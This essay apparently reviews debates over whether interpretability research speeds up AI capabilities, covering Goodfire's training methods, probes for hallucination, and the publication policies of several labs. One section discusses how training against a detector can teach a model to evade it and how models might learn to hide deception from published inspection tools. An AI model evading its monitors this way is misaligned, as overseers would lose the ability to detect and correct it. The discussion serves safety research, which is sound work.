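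Researchers outside interpretability often cited interpretability research, and many of those surveyed considered it important for progress in the field. The annotated papers included many new methods based on interpretability findings. However, the most influential papers from outside interpretability cited such findings but drew their main ideas from elsewhere.

This fits the story of H3 fairly well, since interpretability inspires many new methods and few of them change the field. But the study counts a lot of work that Kross was not writing about, including analyses of models' behavior that don't examine their internals. It also can't show what happens at the companies with the strongest models, which often don't publish what made a model better. An engineer could read about a new circuit and change a training run because of it without ever citing the research.

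### Training on interpretability

Interpretability could help more if developers used it while training a model. The start-up Goodfire is working on this under the name "intentional design". Its co-founder Tom McGrath sets out the plan in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). Developers now choose some data, train the model, test it and adjust, and they find out only afterwards what the model learned from the data. McGrath wants them to see what the model is about to learn from each example and to choose which parts it should learn.

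His illustration is a text in which the model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would improve its arithmetic and also make it a pirate. Goodfire breaks the training update down with a sparse autoencoder, which supplies a list of "features", directions in the model's internal activity that carry labels such as "pirate speech". Training computes a gradient, which shows how a change in that activity would affect the model's error. If feature *j* has direction **d**ⱼ and is active to degree *a*ⱼ(*t*) at token *t*, where the gradient is **g**(*t*), its score is the average over all tokens of

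*a*ⱼ(*t*) × (**d**ⱼ · **g**(*t*))

A large score means the example would change the model's use of that feature a lot. The scores for the pirate text also showed some unintended lessons, such as using more encouraging language and starting more sentences with "So". A person could then ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and software would match the request to the labels and block the matching parts of the update. McGrath also imagines a language model doing this for every example, guided by a written constitution.

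Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient does not work, because the model learns the same thing another way. McGrath writes that other algorithms, which follow the principle of not fighting the training process, allow this kind of selection, but doesn't explain them in the essay.

Goodfire's main experiment so far concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Language models carry internal signs of whether a claim is true, which a simple detector called a probe can pick up. Goodfire used the probe's readings as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model received a higher reward when the probe found fewer hallucinations. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire report that this training made a system based on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 58% less likely to hallucinate, with no loss on standard benchmarks.

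That result is hard to place on Kross's scale because a model that makes fewer things up is both more honest and a better product. McGrath expects intentional design in general to improve alignment and let models learn from much less data. If so, it would be a case where Kross's rules on cheaper training and on steering conflict.

Amodei has written that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a unique commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions, and that competitors who dislike this should invest in it too. He wants to encourage competitors to invest for the sake of safety, but a company that invests in interpretability for profit will also use it to improve its products.

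### Does the model learn to hide?

Critics on LessWrong had a different worry about Goodfire, calling its plan an instance of "the most forbidden technique", which means training a model against the tool people use to inspect it. If developers penalize a model whenever a detector finds unwanted reasoning, training may remove that reasoning or change it into a form the detector misses. In the second case the developers are worse off than before, because the model is no better and the detector no longer reveals the problem.

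McGrath accepts that naive versions fail in this way. To avoid this in its hallucination experiment, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The copy processes the trained model's output, and the probe examines the copy's internal activity. Because training doesn't change the copy, the trained model cannot raise its reward by rearranging its own internal activity. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training and, more surprisingly, that the probe could still detect hallucinations when run on the trained model itself.

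This is good evidence that training on a probe need not ruin it. But the trained model can still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy represents as true, and a more capable model might be better at finding them. Hallucination is also an easy case, because people can check the facts independently. Developers trying to train away a model's tendency to deceive them would have no such check, so they would need the detector most when they could not tell whether it still worked.

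The critics extended the objection to breaking training updates into labelled parts. One of them argued that choosing among the parts is safe only if people understand all of them correctly, since otherwise the pressure moves into the parts they don't understand. This seems right about the risk but too strong as a standard, because ordinary training also puts pressure on parts that nobody understands, and nobody inspects any of it. The better comparison is with a developer who trains in the usual way and uses interpretability only to check the result. That developer gives up some control during training but gets a more trustworthy check at the end.

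One commenter who took no position on Goodfire defended the general idea with an example from the brain. People seem to have an innate reward that responds to believing a friend is happy or suffering, even when the friend is far away. The brain therefore connects something like an internal reading to its reward, and compassion doesn't usually wear off with age. The commenter thought some such arrangements would be very helpful and others terrible, and that nobody yet had a theory to tell them apart.

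McGrath proposes that developers use faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and reserve slower, more thorough ones for testing the finished model. He admits that this is hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model. He also notes that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so a model that learned to get past one might get past the others.

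He also says Goodfire will invest in studying the problem, expects to release a substantial amount of its interpretability work, and is not trying to build a superintelligence that improves itself. These commitments don't bind another developer that reads the published methods and wants only cheaper training.

### AI systems as interpretability researchers

McGrath's hopes for testing depend mostly on interpretability agents, AI systems that investigate other models on their own. OpenAI's project with GPT-4 and GPT-2 was an early, simple version. An agent can also form a hypothesis about a model, run an experiment and revise the hypothesis. If such agents became good and cheap to run, a developer could use them after each training run to find out what had changed inside the model and why. This would speed up trial and error far more than today's tools do.

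There is little sign of this yet, judging by the 2026 study of such agents that Barez and colleagues cite. Developers can also use the same agents to improve capabilities directly. According to Kimi, an early version of K3 did most of its team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run a model on its chips. For a company that only wants a faster or stronger model, this is a more obvious use of an agent than studying neurons.

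### Do safety and capabilities rise together?

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that interpretability could do more for capabilities as it improved. He thought it had done little for them by 2023 because it was still very bad, and far short of the understanding needed for alignment. As a rough standard for that understanding, he suggested that people would have to know language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand in the programming language C. Anyone who could do that would probably also see how to build much better models, he argued, since people had found the current designs mostly by guesswork and had no reason to think they were near the limit of what the hardware and data allow. Hobbhahn and Chan agreed that a tool's potential for capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment.

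The usual reply is that AI has advanced mostly through broad insights combined with trial and error, as Hobbhahn and Chan noted, rather than through understanding. Discussing H3, Chan added that almost every attempt to build extra structure into networks loses its benefit as the models grow, a pattern known as the "bitter lesson". He allowed a few exceptions, including attention and the residual connections that let information skip layers. He didn't know of any capability gain credited to interpretability that had lasted at scale. Kimi K3 now makes that claim harder to maintain, although interpretability's contribution to its design is small and disputed.

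The reply describes the past, while Bushnaq was predicting what would happen if interpretability succeeds, so both could be right. But his prediction has a gap, because understanding how a network works doesn't necessarily show how to improve on it. A complete account of GPT-2 might show that the network is enormously wasteful, or that it stores millions of separate facts and patterns that no better design could fit in less space.

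The two kinds of usefulness may also grow at different rates. A capabilities researcher needs only one good hint and can test it in a week, losing only some computing time if it fails. Olsson's team had explained a small part of what transformers do, and that was enough for H3. Ruling out deception requires knowing that it isn't hidden anywhere in the network, which takes understanding much closer to Bushnaq's standard. Partial understanding is still useful for safety, as the audits at Anthropic show. But gains in capabilities are likely to come before researchers reach the most ambitious goal, proving that a model is safe, as Soares expected.

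## How results are held back, and what that costs

Kross gives rules for sorting projects by danger, but he doesn't set out steps for deciding whom to tell about a finding that could make models stronger. Hobbhahn and Chan had proposed such steps a month before his essay, under the name "differential publishing". Researchers would share each result as widely as its likely benefits and risks justified, and would at first show the riskiest ones only to a few trusted people and organisations.

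Hobbhahn and Chan gave five reasons to publish. Alignment probably needs many people to combine different approaches, which is much harder if they can't see one another's work. Newcomers without connections can't read documents that circulate privately. Publications help researchers find jobs and help organisations win over funders. They also attract people from other fields, and mechanistic interpretability suits academic conferences because it is less speculative than most alignment work. Finally, researchers check their results more carefully when they expect strangers to read them, and publishing brings them useful criticism.

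A researcher can send a private document to a small circle, post on LessWrong or its sister site the Alignment Forum, put a paper on a preprint server, or submit it to a major conference. Each step generally brings more readers, but most people in machine learning don't work on alignment, and many have reasons to care about capabilities. A forum post can also reach far beyond its usual audience through a popular Twitter thread, as happened with Nanda's work on modular addition.

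Hobbhahn and Chan sorted results roughly by type to decide how widely to share them. They considered foundational insights the riskiest, because these can change how people design or train models. Detection methods, such as probes, are less risky. Finding another circuit (a group of components that together perform some recognisable task) carries very little risk.

Their main example of a foundational insight is about superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. They thought a breakthrough in understanding superposition could greatly improve interpretability but might also lead to transformers that need a tenth of the computing power. A technique that only separates the overlapping concepts would be less likely to help capabilities. They advised researchers who were unsure to ask someone more senior, and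 told beginners without a mentor not to worry much, since a first project is very unlikely to do serious harm.

Hobbhahn and Chan also mentioned a danger that doesn't fit this sorting well. If researchers publish their best tests for deception, developers may train models against them, the problem Goodfire's critics raised. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommended keeping some tests in reserve. By that reasoning, a new detection method could be the result most worth withholding, even if it doesn't improve capabilities. Future AI systems might also read about the methods people use to inspect them. Barez and colleagues similarly suggest that capable models could learn to represent information in ways that resist published techniques.

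### Secrecy by default at Conjecture

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out a much more detailed procedure. Conjecture, then a young company working on alignment, wanted to control infohazards, information that does harm when it spreads. The policy covered only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI. This included code that trains networks faster and the fact that Conjecture was interested in a published technique for doing so, because that could draw other people's attention to the technique.

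Each project at Conjecture is secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. A private project is open to certain groups, such as Conjecture and a partner organisation, and a public one is open to everybody. Secret and private projects each have an access document, which records who knows about the project and which details they may discuss more freely. An "infohazard coordinator" has access to all of them. Conjecture gave this job to its chief executive, Connor Leahy.

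When a project begins, the coordinator and the project's leader discuss what it covers, who already knows about it and who should know. A project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Anyone can ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. A member who wants to add someone first consults the project's leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settles any dispute and can veto even a unanimous decision. Members are supposed to share information in conversation and avoid writing it down. Anyone who intentionally leaks a secret, including a senior leader, loses their job.

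Making a project more open takes more agreement. A secret project can become private only if all its members and the coordinator consent. Making a private project public requires the consent of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, among others, as the trusted outsiders.

The company justified short lists with arithmetic. If each of *n* people keeps its secrets with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that they all do is *pⁿ*. For 30 people, this is 74% when *p* is 99%, 21% when it is 95% and 4% when it is 90%. If only five people know, and each is 95% reliable, it is 77%. The calculation is useful for deciding how many people to tell, but it doesn't account for differences in the damage leaks do. An employee who mentions an idea to a friend in another profession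 does much less damage than one who explains it to a competitor.

One reader of the policy pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because every member of the group that knows it has to agree. If each of ten members had a 90% chance of agreeing, and they decided independently, all ten would agree only 35% of the time. In practice they would talk it over, but one cautious member could still block publication indefinitely.

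Conjecture recognised that secrecy has drawbacks. It thought most ideas were valuable mainly for prompting other people's thinking, which they can't do if nobody hears them. It also expected secret work to be emotionally hard on employees who socialised mostly with colleagues. Another reader worried that a busy coordinator would delay research, and imagined a project finishing two months late because its members kept waiting for permission to consult somebody.

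These rules may not matter much in 2026, because Conjecture moved away from interpretability within about a year of publishing them and Leahy stopped running the company this year. They are still an unusually complete public template.

### What other laboratories disclose about their rules

Anthropic has revealed less. Chris Olah, a co-founder who leads its interpretability research, said in March 2023 that the company treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe.

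Kross's complaint about the leading companies came two months later, and he acknowledged that they might have policies he didn't know about. Anthropic did have one, but outsiders can't tell how strict it was or whether it has changed since. The policy also covered only what the company published. Anthropic's own engineers, who build some of the world's most capable models, would still have access to any result it withheld.

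One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team felt substantial pressure to produce work that would help colleagues improve capabilities. Another thought the team probably had almost complete autonomy in choosing its research, and that the company influenced it mainly through hiring and culture.

Hobbhahn went on to co-found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), adopts differential publishing by name. Every new project starts at the highest level of privacy, and anyone who wants to lower it must justify the change. Staff share sensitive information with as few people as is practical and redact it from publications. They also run an experiment only if they expect its benefits to clearly outweigh its harms, which can prevent dangerous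 results from being produced at all.

Google DeepMind, which also publishes interpretability research, has restricted publication for commercial reasons. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of Financial Times reporting, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, objected that the restrictions would stifle innovation.

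People who want AI to advance more slowly may welcome that effect. But a company protecting its competitive position will withhold whatever is commercially valuable, which may include useful safety methods. The company can still use everything it withholds internally.

### A closed network of researchers

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares endorsed a closed network across organisations whose members would keep sharing results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that, given "magic coordination powers", he would make this community large and thriving, and have it keep its promise until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely.

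One reader of Soares's post suggested central lists of trusted people and organisations, confidentiality agreements and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The reader accepted that this would make research less efficient but knew of no solution with smaller drawbacks. Bushnaq wanted to set up such agreements early, even if they relied only on people's honour, because leaving it until just before they became essential would take up time when there was least to spare. No such network is publicly known to exist.

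Conjecture's arithmetic would also apply to a large network. If each of 200 members had a 99% chance of keeping the network's secrets, the chance that nobody leaked would be about 13%. If a member broke the promise not to advance capabilities, that could be even harder to notice than a leak, since the member could apply an insight inside a company without telling anyone.

### The dispute over publishing

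James Payor, who commented on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, made a strong case for restraint. He admired the research on transformer circuits, the line of work at Anthropic that led to induction heads, but expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful". He argued that good papers attract people who want to understand models but also inspire architectural work such as Hyena. To him, improving capabilities seemed easier than understanding them, and far more people had reasons to try. He also distrusted prestige from capabilities researchers, since they will give the most prestige to work that helps them. He preferred to recruit people through workshops with invited participants.

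Hobbhahn and Chan gave two more reasons for care. First, publication is practically irreversible, because someone may have saved a copy of a deleted paper or remember its method. A researcher who waits can still publish later, although others can't use the result in the meantime. Second, most findings change little, but a few may have enormous effects, as the original transformer paper did. Publishing five minor results without harm is therefore poor evidence that a major one will be safe. Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged that benefits are just as unequal. This unequal impact is a reason to examine the rare major result closely, but it does little to support secrecy about the rest.

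Ngo thought researchers should publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He considered the harm from publishing such a minor concern that he suspected objectors were following a moral rule against helping capabilities, without estimating the actual effects. He was sceptical of applying new moral rules to such complex decisions, and his objection would apply equally to Kross's rules.

One commenter reasoned that sharing results should help interpretability much more than capabilities in relative terms, because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne added that many of his colleagues would publish papers on machine learning anyway, and that he would rather they wrote about interpretability. On the other side, a commenter guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by around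 10%, enough to shift the chance of human extinction by between 0.1% and 1%. None of them had measured these effects, and even if sharing helped interpretability more in relative terms, the absolute gain for capabilities could still be harmful.

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, thought the choice of research mattered more than the decision to publish. If publishing a project would do harm, he thought, the researcher should probably have chosen one that more clearly helped alignment. He wanted a large field whose members admired scientific understanding and control of models, and said he would be sad if researchers gained status by making models better. He still thought it worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding. But he considered the indirect effects of fundamental insights and of a growing field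 too hard to track, and feared that trying to track them would paralyse people.

Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, also thought that people should often avoid work too risky to publish, because others can misuse or copy it. He wanted any such work to be done by people with no stake in the potential profits. He doubted that mechanistic interpretability deserved special suspicion when reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's ratings of their answers, was already changing the world. He also thought it might be especially important to publish the many interpretability techniques that make models less capable.

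Nanda and Casper are right that secrecy is a poor substitute for choosing a better project. But as Nanda acknowledged, researchers can't always foresee what a project will find. The team that studied induction heads was trying to explain transformers, and the possible use of its findings in H3 was much clearer afterwards. So a laboratory needs a way to handle unexpected findings even if it chooses its projects well.

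In a comment on Soares's post, the LessWrong user 1a3orn objected to secrecy for a more practical reason. 1a3orn argued that people underestimate the harm it does when they imagine interpretability as a search for one great insight. The field also produces tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes. Early cars and guns improved this way, as did the software libraries for building neural networks. If open tools brought capabilities forward by six months over five years but let every developer look inside their models fairly easily, 1a3orn would prefer that world to a slower one without the tools.

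This argument is persuasive for software, which a closed group would test on fewer models and in fewer ways, but less so for a single fact that a competitor could use immediately. A laboratory could release its general tools and still withhold a discovery it made with them. The six-month figure is also invented, and someone who expected the tools to miss the most dangerous forms of deception would reject the trade-off.

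Knowledge of a model's internals can also help people who attack its safeguards. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to weigh the harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to work with developers to fix a deployed model's flaws before describing them publicly. But they reject restrictions on interpretability research itself, because openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

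Telling the developer first works for a flaw the developer can repair, but it would not help with the danger that most concerned Kross. If a researcher discovers a cheaper way to train powerful models, there is nothing to repair, and the developer is the one most likely to use the method.

### What Kross's rules would change

Kross's rules could form part of such a procedure, but they would often give different answers from Hobbhahn and Chan's sorting:

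| Result | Kross's rules | Hobbhahn and Chan's sorting |
|---|---|---|
| A foundational insight that makes training cheaper | Dangerous | High risk |
| A foundational insight that makes models easier to steer | Less dangerous | High risk |
| A probe that detects deception but cannot change it | Dangerous | Lower risk |
| Another circuit, with no means of changing it | Dangerous | Very low risk |

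The last two rows cover much ordinary research. Hobbhahn and Chan would let a student publish an analysis of another circuit without much worry, but the same project would be suspect under Kross's rule on observation. Their answer seems better for most circuits, because other interpretability researchers can check the new example and a capabilities researcher can do little with it.

Induction heads are harder to classify. They are a circuit, but an unusually important one, so a reviewer could have called the discovery either very low risk or foundational. Kross's rule would have flagged it immediately, along with almost every other attempt to explain a network without changing it. A laboratory that withheld everything the rule flagged would have withheld the discovery of induction heads, but it would also have kept most of its research private.

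Kross's rules are the more permissive on steering. Nanda expected that using interpretability to guide training would easily improve both capabilities and alignment, and thought researchers should practise it anyway. Goodfire's work on hallucinations uses interpretability this way. Under Kross's rule on steering, such a method counts as less dangerous, but a reviewer still has to ask how much it helps capabilities before deciding who should see it.

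The rules would be more useful at the start of a project, when Nanda and Casper wanted researchers to make the important choice. A researcher could take a few minutes to ask whether the project could give anyone a way to change a model's behaviour. If not, they could try to add one, or explain what else the project would do for safety. A probe that can't change a model's behaviour would still pass if it helped a company decide against releasing the model.

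Kross would also change who sees a risky result first. Hobbhahn and Chan would start with trusted people and organisations, but they do not say whether these include companies that build leading models. Kross says that releasing a result to those companies could raise the risk of catastrophe, so his reviewers would have to come from elsewhere. That would exclude many of the people best able to judge the result, and the remaining reviewers might not have access to the models it most needs to be tested on.
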